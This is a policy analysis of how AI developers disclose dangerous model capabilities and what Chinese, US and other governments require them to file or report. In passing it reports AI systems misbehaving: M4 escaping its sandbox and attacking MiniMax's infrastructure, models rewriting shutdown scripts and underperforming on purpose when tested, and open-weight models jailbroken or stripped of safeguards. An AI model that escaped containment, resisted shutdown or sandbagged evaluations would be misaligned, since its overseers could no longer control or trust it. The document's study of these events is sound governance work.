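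The delay was also limited. As noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) points out, Z.ai had promised at launch to release the weights in two weeks, and they were still unavailable on 18 August. Z.ai had therefore announced a release date before finishing the safety work, although it could presumably have postponed the release if the work had gone badly. Z.ai released the weights of the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash while the main model's were still unavailable. It acknowledged that it would have no control over how people modified or used the main model once the weights were public. OpenAI and Anthropic address the same risk by requiring organisations to register before they can use the models most capable of exploiting security flaws.

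MiniMax disclosed more in December 2026 about M4, its new flagship model. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) lists the disclosures. In testing and training, M4 broke modern encryption schemes with no publicly reported breaks and found numerous serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used kinds of software. It also combined vulnerabilities to escape a sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and to attack MiniMax's infrastructure. MiniMax strengthened its internal security as a result.

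Ma was writing for the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper that presented the disclosures as a sign of responsible Chinese companies, so the framing calls for some caution. But few companies would want to publish that last finding. MiniMax said it had restricted some of M4's capabilities in the public version and would offer them separately to a limited group of approved Chinese research institutions.

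US practice is also uneven. OpenAI gave an early warning about Astra and Anthropic published Risk Reports, but xAI released Grok 4 without a model card. In these cases, Z.ai and MiniMax told the public more in 2026 about a dangerous capability than xAI did about Grok 4 at launch.

### What outsiders learn from testing open models

When a developer publishes little, other organisations can fill part of the gap by testing its open-weight models. For example, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, assessed GLM-5.2. It found that the model's safeguards allowed it to help develop cyber exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the US models used for comparison. But GLM-5.2 seemed harder to hijack, or to jailbreak by wording requests so that it ignores its restrictions, than other Chinese open-weight models CAISI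 had evaluated.

Z.ai's cyber scores for GLM-5.3 don't include results of this kind. The practical importance of these results is debatable because, as CAISI itself notes, anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can get around its safeguards. Weak safeguards can also help defenders. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach involving OpenAI's models after the guardrails on US frontier models hindered its work.

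Outside testers can also show what a developer's headline score means. In Z.ai's tests, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench. The US and UK AI safety institutes had tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026 and looked at the worst possible outcome, in which the model runs arbitrary code on the target system. Kimi K3 did not achieve this on any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable proprietary models, with their safeguards off, achieved it on an average of 20. Both results can be right if the overall score also gives credit for partial progress towards an attack.

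Some outside testers publish too little for readers to judge a particular developer. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the state think tank that announced the 2024 safety pledge, released evaluations of 15 models from three companies in July 2025. It has found serious safety and security risks in Chinese models, but ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* points out that most of its reported results are anonymous. Anonymity may make companies more willing to take part, but it also means customers can't tell which models did badly.

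Even a thorough outside test can't replace a developer's own disclosure. Concordia AI's shutdown test, for example, could not show whether DeepSeek had run a similar test before release, what it had found, or whether anyone had argued for a delay. A bad result from an outside test is consistent with two very different failures, because the developer may never have looked for the problem or may have known about it and released the model anyway.

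Outsiders also see only the released version of a model, and only after its release. M4's attacks on MiniMax's infrastructure occurred during internal testing and training. Someone who downloaded the public weights might discover that the model was capable of such an attack, but not that it had already carried one out. They could not test the capabilities that MiniMax reserved for approved institutions, which are presumably the ones it was most concerned about.

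## When do developers promise to tell a government about a dangerous model?

Few developers have publicly promised to tell a government if they find that a model is dangerous. Anthropic made the firmest promise, in its 2025 policy, and Google DeepMind made a more conditional one. OpenAI and xAI said in a 2025 survey that they had no written requirement to notify anyone. G42 and NAVER write only about working with public bodies. Z.ai says its policy requires it to tell a regulator, but it hasn't published a framework that would let outsiders check this.

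These promises matter most for models that a developer uses only internally, because a promise to publish on release doesn't cover them. Thieves could steal such a model's weights, and a competitor may be close to building something similar. A government that knew about the model could help protect it or start preparing for attacks that such models make easier.

Companies may also hesitate to make this promise because an early test result could be wrong, a confidential report could leak, or the government could respond in ways they dislike. According to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 on national security grounds within days of its release in June 2026. A developer that fears such an order may not want to promise an early warning.

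### Anthropic's promise and the 2026 rewrite

Anthropic promised to tell "a relevant U.S. Government entity" about any model that needed safeguards beyond its AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2) Standard, as quoted in the Future of Life Institute's evidence from November 2025. ASL-2 was the set of safeguards for models that had not crossed the thresholds for stricter protection.

The trigger didn't depend on release, so the promise covered even a model that only Anthropic's staff used. But Anthropic could choose which agency to tell, when to tell it and what to say. A phone call saying that a new model needed stronger safeguards would have been enough. Anthropic also didn't have to announce that it had given notice, so outsiders couldn't check whether it had.

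The trigger also becomes less useful over time. Once all of a company's best models need more than ASL-2 protection, an official learns little from hearing that the next one does too, and the sentence includes no second trigger for a further jump in ability.

Anthropic's version history doesn't mention what happened to this promise when the company rewrote the policy in February 2026. The wording would at least have had to change, because Anthropic now bases its safety recommendations on arguments that the risks are low rather than on numbered safety levels.

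Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits the company to share information with policymakers if a model crosses the higher of its two biological and chemical thresholds. A model crosses this threshold if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few hundred leading specialists the team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon capable of harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic will share the ways of making such a weapon that it considers most worrying, along with its recommendations for early detection and response.

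This could be more useful to a health ministry than a bare notice. However, Anthropic could share all of it without revealing that one of its models had crossed the threshold, and it has set no deadline for doing so. "Policymakers" could also mean legislators, who can't do much about a particular model at short notice. At the lower threshold, which concerns known kinds of weapon, Anthropic plans safeguards and public updates in its Risk Reports, but its plan doesn't include telling a government.

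Anthropic covers its legal duties in separate documents. In December 2025, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework for California's Senate Bill 53, including its plans for responding to safety incidents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The law requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days and to give the state confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, as Anthropic explained when it endorsed the bill. A worrying test result isn't obviously an incident, since nobody has misused the model and nothing has gone wrong. The summaries are therefore closer than the incident reports to what Anthropic promised in 2025.

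### Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind says it will "aim to share relevant information with appropriate government authorities" if a model reaches a critical capability level (its term for a capability threshold) and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". It limits this to cases where sharing would help to make frontier AI safer. The Future of Life Institute noted that version 3.0 of the framework kept this clause from version 2.0.

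The word "unmitigated" narrows the clause considerably. If Google DeepMind finds a dangerous ability, restricts access to the model and decides that the restrictions are adequate, the clause doesn't require it to tell anyone. One sensible reason for this is that officials can't do much with frequent notices about problems that developers have already handled. But the developer judges its own safeguards, so if they are weaker than it believes, the government gets no warning of a real danger.

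In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute published survey answers from OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI, now Z.ai. The institute asked whether each company had a formal, written policy requiring it to notify outside authorities if testing showed that a model exceeded the company's limit for unacceptable risk, even if the company would never release the model. OpenAI and xAI both answered that they had no such requirement. These answers are fairly credible because neither company had much to gain from making its policy look weaker than it was.

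In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no commitment to notify a government at OpenAI, Meta or xAI. In its Summer 2026 index, it was still urging OpenAI to commit to notifying authorities when a model crosses a risk threshold.

A company can warn a government without having promised to. Officials could read OpenAI's early announcement about Astra, for example, along with everyone else.

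Governments also learn from the reports developers publish about misuse of their models. OpenAI published eight between February 2024 and October 2025, including some on state-affiliated hackers and covert influence operations. Anthropic and Google have published similar reports. Meta regularly reports on covert influence operations on its platforms, but the Future of Life Institute found no equivalent for its frontier models. These reports describe attempts to misuse models that were already available, so they are no substitute for early warning about an unreleased one.

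### Telling competitors

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, has an information-sharing agreement that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have signed. The Future of Life Institute summarises its three categories:

- vulnerabilities that could compromise the safety or security of AI systems
- threats involving unauthorised access to frontier models or manipulation of them
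- capabilities that could cause harm to society on a large scale.

The agreement covers only risks to national security and public safety, such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks. A model that crossed a biological threshold would fit the third category. Competitors could then test their own models for the same ability and compare safeguards, which could prevent harm if they were about to release a similar model. But competitors can't investigate a suspected attacker or prepare hospitals for an outbreak.

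It is unclear how the companies use the agreement in practice. The agreement is for sharing information between companies, so a government would receive that information only if a company chose to pass it on. There is also no public evidence that xAI systematically shares information about incidents or model failures with other companies.

### G42, NAVER and DeepSeek

In the summary of its framework, G42 says it "actively collaborates with regulatory bodies", universities and industry experts to improve safety and promote global standards. It doesn't name a regulator or any event that would require G42 to contact one. G42's Frontier AI Governance Board oversees incident response, but the summary mentions no duty to report an incident to the UAE government or anyone else.

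A company that promises to notify a government breaks that promise if it stays silent about even one dangerous model. Anthropic would have broken its 2025 promise by staying silent about a model that needed more than ASL-2 protection. G42 promised to collaborate, which it could do by discussing standards with a regulator every month, even if it never mentioned a dangerous model.

NAVER is similarly vague. It says it collaborates with government bodies and safety networks to bring outside views into its framework, so there it mainly receives information. It also works with South Korea's AI Safety Institute and the Telecommunications Technology Association to take part in global discussions and share its experience. These contacts would make it easier for NAVER to raise a concern, but the framework does not require it to.

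Press accounts of DeepSeek's policy focus on decisions inside the company. Yicai Global reports that the ethics committee's members come from teams including management, security, legal and policy, and ChinaTechNews reports that safety evaluation teams must be independent of those that manage releases. Neither outlet nor 刘 mentions a promise to inform an authority. DeepSeek may still have made one, since a reporter could easily leave one sentence out of an article about a 12-page document. The internal framework behind the document may also contain unpublished instructions on contacting regulators. In the 2024 Chinese safety commitments, DeepSeek did promise to be open with governments about what frontier models can do, but without a trigger or deadline.

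### Can outsiders trust Z.ai's survey answers?

Zhipu gave a firmer answer than OpenAI or xAI in the July 2025 survey. It said its policy required it to promptly tell a competent regulator if a model exceeded its limit for unacceptable risk. None of the three companies chose the option that also required a public statement once making one would no longer worsen security risks.

Zhipu was also the only one of the three to say it had a 24-hour communication protocol and contacts at government agencies for particular risks, such as biological or cyber. xAI selected only the options for withdrawing a model or restricting its abilities. OpenAI described similar controls and its internal response teams in its own words, but did not mention government contacts. By November, Z.ai also reported having held a full emergency drill within the past year.

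Taken literally, these answers mean that Z.ai, a Chinese company, had promised its regulator more than OpenAI or xAI had promised theirs. But Z.ai chose from answers that the Future of Life Institute wrote, so "prompt disclosure" may not be the wording of its policy. The promise also depends on Z.ai's own limit for unacceptable risk, which outsiders can't know because the company has not published a framework.

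In the same survey, Zhipu (Z.ai) also said it had published its safety framework and was putting it into practice. A year later, the Future of Life Institute wrote in its Summer 2026 index that the company had no published framework. Zhipu may have had a different document in mind, but if its answer about a public document was unreliable, its answers about private policies deserve less weight.

The communication protocol is more credible because Chinese AI companies already have to deal with regulators, for example by reporting unlawful AI-generated content. But a protocol and a list of contacts only help staff reach the government quickly, and don't show that staff would have to report a bad result from an internal test.

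### A worked example: an unreleased model crosses a biological threshold

Suppose an internal test on day 0 shows that a new model could seriously help someone make a biological weapon. The result crosses the developer's threshold, if the developer has set one. Only the developer's staff can use the model, and its public release is planned for day 120. The table shows what each developer has promised to tell people outside the company, leaving aside its legal duties.

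| Developer | Who is promised word? | When? | With what detail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2025 policy) | A US government entity | No deadline | Unspecified |
| Anthropic (version 3.4) | Policymakers, at the higher threshold | No deadline | Ways of making the weapon and policy recommendations |
| Google DeepMind (version 3.0) | "Appropriate" authorities, if the risk is material and unmitigated | No deadline | "Relevant information" |
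| OpenAI | The public | On release | "Preparedness findings" |
| Meta and xAI | No government | – | – |
| G42 (web summary) | The public | In an annual report | Unspecified |
| NAVER | Users and the public | "Regularly" | "Activities and outcomes" |
| DeepSeek | The public | On release | Summary of results, conclusions and reasons |
| Z.ai (survey answer) | A regulator | Promptly | Unspecified |

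Only Anthropic's 2025 policy and Z.ai's survey answer clearly promise to tell a government about this particular model whether or not the company releases it. Z.ai's answer promises prompt notice, but Anthropic could have kept its promise by giving notice after day 120. If OpenAI or DeepSeek cancelled the release on day 60, its publication promise would never take effect. G42 might not publish its next annual report until almost a year after the test, and it could keep its promise without mentioning the model.

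Anthropic's 30-day deadline for analysing riskier internal models applies to the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions or automates research. A purely biological finding might not trigger the deadline. If it didn't, the public would have to wait for the model's release or a later Risk Report that covered it, rather than hearing by about day 30.

Whether Google DeepMind would tell a government about a dangerous model depends on what the company thinks of its safeguards. For example, if it restricts access on day 1 and decides that this is enough, it has no reason under its framework to contact a government. If staff find on day 40 that the restrictions don't work, the risk may count as unmitigated, and the company should then aim to share what it knows. In this case, a government would hear about the model only after the first safeguards had failed, if at all.

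NAVER's framework has no biological threshold, so the finding would trigger no special step on day 0. Staff could still treat it as a threat to life and physical safety, one of the framework's main concerns, and take it to the AI Safety Center and the board. At DeepSeek, the finding would affect the model's tier and its assessed distance from a red line. Outside experts might learn of it if the ethics committee invited them to advise.

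G42, NAVER and Z.ai also signed the Seoul commitments, which include a loosely worded clause on sharing unpublished details with home governments. The clause gives officials in Abu Dhabi, Seoul and Beijing a reason to ask about a dangerous model, but it sets no deadline, and officials would first need to know there was something to ask about.

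## What must Chinese developers file with the state, and how much of it is public?

Chinese developers must give the state a lot of information about the AI services they offer to the public, but outsiders see little more than an entry on a list. In an algorithm filing, a company describes an algorithm to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and assesses its safety. In a generative AI registration, it submits a longer safety assessment of a chatbot or similar service. Unlike the promises DeepSeek and Z.ai have made, both procedures are compulsory. But they mainly concern the content a service might show its users, and neither covers a model the developer uses only internally.

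### Algorithm filing

The duty to file comes from rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect on 1 March 2022. They apply to anyone who uses such algorithms to provide internet information services in China (Article 2). The definition includes algorithms that generate content, so the rules cover chatbots as well as video feeds. The CAC issued the rules jointly with the ministries for industry and policing and the market regulator. An earlier draft had put the CAC alone in charge, according to the notes to a translation by Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022), *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*.

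A provider must file if its service has "public opinion attributes" or could mobilise people. In *AI合规实务文章系列(一)*, the lawyers 王 and 杨 list the services the CAC puts in this group, such as forums, chat rooms, short videos, livestreams and mini-programs. They advise companies to read the phrase broadly, because almost any information service for the public could qualify.

Companies that supply technology to other companies' services may also have to file. Separate rules from January 2023 cover deep synthesis, the Chinese legal term for AI-generated text, images, voices and video. These rules extend the filing duty to both service providers and their technical supporters, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* by 解石坡, 任正奇 and 周浪西 (2026) of the law firm Han Kun.

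The provider must file within ten working days of starting the service. The Guangzhou city government's guide, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, lists four documents:

- a signed commitment
- an account of how the company meets its responsibility for algorithm safety
- a self-assessment of the algorithm's safety
- the text that the company proposes to make public.

Providers also give their name, the form of the service, its field of application and the type of algorithm on the online form. The CAC's template for the self-assessment covers the algorithm's workflow, data and model, how staff can intervene in its output, the risks of misuse, and the company's controls.

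Under Article 25, regulators have 30 working days to accept a complete filing, issue a number and publish it. Article 26 requires the company to display the number prominently and link to the public entry. For deep-synthesis algorithms, the CAC's lists give the algorithm's name, the company and its role, the product, the main purpose and the filing number. The regulator receives the self-assessment but does not publish it.

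A company that doesn't file risks a warning, public criticism or an order to correct the problem. If it fails to comply, or the case is serious, regulators can suspend updates to its service and fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,400 to $14,000), according to the penalty clause reproduced by Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. A large developer could lose far more from the suspension than from the fine.

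Regulators have also learned about the industry from the filings. According to the Carnegie Endowment's history of Chinese AI policy, the recommendation and deep-synthesis rules gave CAC staff practical experience with AI companies. The staff learned which information was useful and which interventions were technically feasible, and later adapted the algorithm registry for generative AI.

### Generative AI registration

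The CAC's first draft of its generative AI rules, from April 2023, would have required training data and outputs to be true, accurate, objective and diverse, which no developer could have guaranteed. After public objections from scholars and private lobbying by companies, the CAC issued milder interim measures in July 2023. The Carnegie Endowment links the change to the government's wish to catch up with the United States after ChatGPT appeared.

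Like the 2022 rules, Article 17 of the interim measures applies to services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The provider of a public generative AI service of this kind must carry out a safety assessment and make an algorithm filing. In practice, this requirement has become a procedure separate from the algorithm filing. Officials call it "launch filing" because a company completes it before opening the service to the public, whereas an algorithm filing can come up to ten working days after launch.

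The company applies to the provincial office of the CAC with an application form, its safety assessment, its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. The provincial office examines the application and passes it to the national CAC. If the CAC accepts it, the service receives a number and appears on a public list that the CAC updates regularly.

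Officials test the models as well as reviewing paperwork. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials ask the models batches of questions, many about politically sensitive subjects (*China deploys censors to create socialist AI*).

A company that builds an application on somebody else's registered model, for example through an API, can use a lighter local procedure, so hundreds of small companies don't have to assess a model they didn't train. The table combines end-of-2025 totals from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) with the January–February and March–April additions from Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026).

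| Period | Generative AI services added | Applications added by the lighter route |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 302 | 105 |
| 2025 | 446 | 330 |
| January–February 2026 | 48 | 46 |
| March–April 2026 | 72 | 49 |
| Total at 30 April 2026 | 868 | 530 |

The total assumes that the CAC removed no entries in 2026. The lists have grown since then. In July 2026, for example, the CAC announced that seven generative AI services that run on phones had completed the procedure, according to *人工智能月刊*, a bulletin from the law firm 植德 (2026). A company therefore can't avoid registration by running its model on the user's device.

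The same bulletin reports that, in the first stage of a CAC campaign against abuses of AI, regulators dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules and removed more than six million pieces of illegal information. The number of products is about ten times the number of entries on the two lists in April. Some of the products may have been unregistered, but others could have been applications built on registered models, so the figure doesn't show how many companies ignore the procedure.

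### What the safety assessment tests

TC260, the standards committee that works under the CAC's guidance, set the pass marks in *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service* in February 2024. Its specific numbers make the document easier to follow than the interim measures. A national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025.

The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. It draws at least 1,000 of them to test the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.

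The company also tests when the model refuses to answer, using two further banks of at least 500 questions each. It draws at least 300 questions from each bank. The first bank contains questions the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of those drawn. The second contains questions the model should answer, and it may refuse no more than 5%. The second test stops a developer from passing by making the model refuse every question about Chinese history or politics.

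The 31 risks fall into five groups:

- eight kinds of content that violate "core socialist values", including subversion, separatism, terrorism and pornography
- nine kinds of discrimination
- five commercial violations, such as revealing trade secrets
- seven violations of individual rights, such as privacy
- two failures of accuracy or reliability, for services in sensitive fields such as medicine.

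None of the five groups measures whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, break into a computer network or escape human control. Some test questions may still touch on these subjects. For example, a request for help with a terrorist attack using a pathogen would fit the first group, and the model would have to refuse it. But a refusal test can't measure how much the model knows. Two models could both refuse 290 of 300 questions, even if only one of them could help an expert make a weapon with its safeguards removed.

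The 2024 document does mention severe risks in its general provisions, which direct providers to pay attention to AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to the possible use of generative AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. That passage sets no test or pass mark for these risks.

### What the public can see about one chatbot

Suppose a company in Guangzhou trains its own model and wants to open a chatbot to the public on 1 June. It starts the generative AI registration months earlier. The Guangdong office of the CAC asks for changes to the list of blocked keywords, then sends the application to Beijing, where the central CAC accepts it in May. The company opens the chatbot on 1 June and has ten working days to submit its algorithm filing, if it hasn't already.

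| Information about the chatbot | Can the public read it? | Can the CAC read it? |
|---|---|---|
| Company, service name, province, date and registration number | Yes | Yes |
| Algorithm's name, product and main purpose | Yes | Yes |
| User agreement | Yes, from the company | Yes |
| Self-assessment of the algorithm | No | Yes |
| Safety assessment and test scores | No | Yes |
| Test questions and blocked keywords | No | Yes |
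| Rules for labelling training data | No | Yes |

A customer can check that the chatbot is on the list and see which company is legally responsible for it, which is useful in a market with many copycat apps. A safety researcher can learn that the chatbot passed, but not its score, which questions it got wrong or what the company changed after the provincial office's comments.

Publishing the test questions would let other developers train their models on the answers. Publishing the keywords would help users get around the filter and show exactly which political subjects the company blocks. These reasons for secrecy don't apply to the test scores, which a company could publish without revealing the questions.

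The CAC can also ask for more than the company filed. Article 19 of the interim measures requires providers to cooperate with inspections and explain the source, size and type of their training data, their labelling rules, and how their algorithms work. It also requires officials to keep trade secrets confidential, so what they learn won't normally become public.

### Internal models and open weights

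The interim measures exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. The company in the earlier example, whose unreleased model crosses a biological threshold, would therefore not have to register the model on day 0. If it cancelled the release on day 60, it might never have to mention the model in either procedure.

Releasing open weights without a public service probably falls outside both procedures too. The 2022 rules apply to providing internet information services, and the interim measures apply to providing generative AI services to the public. Uploading weights for others to download isn't obviously either. The CAC could argue that a download page with a demonstration chatbot is a service. Most large Chinese developers also run a registered chatbot, but registering the chatbot is not an assessment of the weights.

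The rules do apply to companies that use the weights to offer a public service in China. Under the 2024 requirements, such companies were to build on a foundation model that was already registered. A developer that wanted Chinese businesses to adopt its open model therefore had a good reason to register it, even if no law required registration before the weights were released. The rules did not cover foreign users or people who ran the model privately.

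Export rules may add another filing duty. AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) that China had proposed controls on 23 AI technologies in October. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of these technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, called the controls "not the end of open weight".

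### What a company must report when something goes wrong

Three sets of rules require incident reports. Two of them are mainly about content, and the third is about damage to computer systems.

| Rules | What must the company report? | Threshold | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI interim measures, Article 14 | Unlawful content that it discovers, and users' unlawful activity | None | None stated |
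| Deep-synthesis provisions, Articles 10 and 11 | Unlawful or harmful information, and false information made with the service | None | Promptly for Article 10; none stated for Article 11 |
| Cybersecurity incident reporting measures | Harm to networks, data or services | "Relatively major", for example personal data of a million people or direct losses of 5 million yuan | Four hours for most companies; one hour for critical infrastructure |

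Article 14 requires a provider that finds unlawful content to promptly stop generating and transmitting it, correct the model, for example by further training, and report to the authorities. If the provider finds a user breaking the law with its service, it must warn the user or restrict the account, keep records and report that too. This rule could apply to a user who asked for help making a nerve agent, so it covers some of the misuse that frontier safety frameworks address. But the company must first notice the request, and it can't monitor people who run downloaded weights on their own computers.

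The deep-synthesis provisions are similar but add a duty to correct rumours. If someone uses a service to spread a false video of a dam collapse, for example, the provider must publish a correction, keep the records and inform the CAC.

The cybersecurity measures, which took effect on 1 November 2025, have the strictest deadlines. They apply to network operators, which in practice includes any company that runs an online service. An ordinary AI company must report a relatively major incident to the provincial CAC within four hours. If the incident is major or especially serious, the provincial office must report it to the national authorities in Beijing within one hour. An incident counts as major if, for example, it affects the personal data of ten million people or causes losses of 20 million yuan. Within 30 days of dealing with the incident, the company must submit a fuller report on its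 causes, the harm and the lessons.

The most alarming finding in MiniMax's disclosure was that M4 escaped its sandbox and attacked the company's infrastructure during testing and training. No user was involved, so the duty to report users' unlawful activity wouldn't apply. The attack could count as a cybersecurity incident, since the definition includes attacks and software defects. But MiniMax would have had to report it within four hours only if it reached one of the thresholds, such as 5 million yuan in direct losses. If MiniMax contained the attack quickly, it may not have faced any reporting deadline.

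Other recent changes haven't closed this gap. China added a clause on AI to its Cybersecurity Law in 2025, but the clause created no new duties for developers. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* covers the clause and a new standard on AI emergency response, which helps companies grade incidents and decide how to handle them. A company could use the standard to prepare for an incident like M4's, but the standard doesn't require it to report one.

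### When a filed model changes

A company must update its algorithm filing within 10 working days if the filed information changes. If it closes the service, it has 20 working days to cancel the filing. The interim measures apply the same procedures to generative AI. Under the 2024 requirements, providers also had to repeat their own safety assessment after an important update to a model.

How much developers must file depends largely on which updates count as important. A new model with twice the parameters clearly counts, but developers also change a chatbot's behaviour through small rounds of training every few weeks, and filing each of these would be impractical. Yet several small updates could together make a model much more capable, even if none looked important on its own.

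Many entries on the public list give a product name rather than a version number, so a reader who finds a chatbot there can't tell whether the company has since replaced the model behind it. Nor could a reader learn of a jump in hacking ability, such as the one between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, from the date a product was first listed.

### What AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 recommends

TC260 published version 3.0 of its *AI Safety Governance Framework* on 14 September 2026. According to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), a CAC data and technology centre helped to write the framework, so it is a good guide to the regulator's thinking. The framework is guidance rather than law, and a company can't be fined for ignoring it.

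The guidance may still influence what companies do. In 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar 文禹衡 describes it as a ruler that regulators can use to measure companies. Officials deciding whether a company took reasonable care can now compare its conduct with a detailed public document. Companies that follow the guidance can also advertise this to customers.

The recommendations on oversight, as described by 李阳春 of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), would have companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators carry out spot checks. They also call for testing to continue as the technology changes instead of ending at launch. If the CAC made this compulsory, it would fix the main weakness of the present procedure, which is that a company writes much of its own test.

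央广网 reports that version 3.0 calls for better tools to identify AI content and trace problems to their source. Companies should be able to detect, locate and deal with faults, and have an emergency procedure ready. China Daily (2025) reported that version 2.0 had already emphasised labels and traceability for AI-generated content. Traceability has become harder now that an AI agent can use several tools and other companies' services in a single task. Version 3.0 has an appendix on managing agents' risks.

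Recommendations about incidents mostly concern sharing information between organisations. 唐宁, of a cybersecurity industry alliance, told 央广网 that industry bodies could tell AI users and security companies about incidents. TC260 also wants China to build a system of laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response to keep AI under human control. None of these proposals would require a developer to tell the public about a dangerous model.

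TC260 is more direct about the problem of secrecy in the framework. It criticises closed models because a single company designs their safety mechanisms, and the rules are opaque and hard for outsiders to audit. It criticises open models because users can remove the safeguards and the developer can't repair every copy. Version 2.0 had also warned that criminals could use open models to train malicious ones. It proposed a stronger assessment of how flaws spread from one model to another, a remedy the Carnegie Endowment found unsatisfying.

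Version 3.0 also describes severe risks in much more detail than the 2024 test requirements do. TC260 lists models that rewrote shutdown scripts, performed worse on purpose when they detected a test, and broke out of isolation to attack real systems. It warns that AI may already be starting to improve itself, and supports work on shared principles for catastrophic risks.

Other official documents have moved in the same direction, although not all treat the matter as urgent. In September 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter reported that China's AI regulator had flagged the risks of losing control of AI and of combining AI with biology. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank had earlier acknowledged the risk of losing control but gave it medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. A column in Jewish World Review, drawing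 on Concordia AI's 2026 report, describes a shift in concern from what AI systems can say to what they can do, though the registration tests don't yet reflect this shift.

### The planned AI law

China has no general AI law yet. After 2022, the government delayed its plans for one and made smaller changes to existing rules, because it wanted AI companies to grow. The Carnegie Endowment notes that the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state's economic planning agency, gained influence over AI policy in the same period.

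The NDRC said in July 2026 that it would speed up work on an AI law, according to 植德's bulletin. On 3 November, it repeated the promise and added that China would set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). Because the NDRC is responsible for economic growth, it will probably resist any duty that delays a release by months, but it may object less to a duty to report.

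Legal scholars have published their own drafts, which don't commit the government to anything. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* covered an updated draft in 2025, and the newsletter covered expert drafts again in October 2026.

A law covering a model's whole life cycle could apply before release, unlike the interim measures. For severe risks, that would matter more than higher fines, because the state would have a legal right to hear about a dangerous model while only its developer's staff could use it.

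### Does filing make developers accountable?

Filing makes developers accountable to the state. A Chinese company can't decide that its public chatbot is too unimportant to assess, as it could with a voluntary framework. It must state who is legally responsible for the service, hand over its test results and wait for a decision before launch. Regulators can cancel a filing that contains false information, and they can later inspect the service and suspend it. Few of the publication and notification clauses in US frameworks give an outsider comparable power over the developer.

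This system is stronger than the list suggests, and a Chinese developer that has published no safety results may still have shown results to regulators. Some of the models without published results in the SemiAnalysis count must have gone through the CAC's tests.

The argument is weaker for severe risks, because the CAC may know a lot about whether a chatbot will insult a national leader but very little about whether it could help design a pathogen. Officials could ask for biological test results during an inspection, but a company that never ran the tests would have none to provide. Companies also write the self-assessments, and they know their models far better than the officials who read those assessments.

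Chinese lawyers have criticised the procedure. In *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善*, 刘田龙 (2025) argues that the rules leave unclear what an algorithm filing must contain and lack a proper mechanism for disclosing information to the public. The legal status of a filing is also disputed. In principle, a filing only records information and does not give permission as a licence does. This affects what a company can do if the CAC turns it down, because a refusal to record something is harder to challenge than a refusal of permission.

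People outside the government can see from the list which services passed, but not how many applications the CAC rejected or why. They also can't tell a service that barely reached 90% from one that scored 99%. The CAC could fix this without new tests by publishing each service's scores next to its registration number, since companies already have to calculate them.

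## What must developers report by law in the United States, the European Union, South Korea and the UAE?

California requires the largest AI developers to publish a summary of safety results with each new frontier model, and New York will do the same from 1 January 2027. The EU receives more detailed reports than either state but requires developers to publish less. South Korea's law requires reports only on models trained with more computing power than any South Korean developer is known to have used, and the UAE has no comparable law.

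### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. The strictest requirements apply to "large frontier developers", whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

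A large developer must publish a framework and comply with it, so the state can penalise it for breaking promises that used to be voluntary. The framework must cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, outside assessment, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of internal use. But the developer chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, so it could set a very high threshold and still satisfy the law.

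Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. For smaller companies, the report is mostly product information, such as supported languages and intended uses. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators, and the other steps it took under its framework. It can publish this information in a system card. A large developer that released a new frontier model without such a document, as xAI did with Grok 4 in 2025, would now be breaking the law.

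"Deploy" includes making a model available for others to copy or modify, so, unlike China's registration rules, the duty clearly covers open weights.

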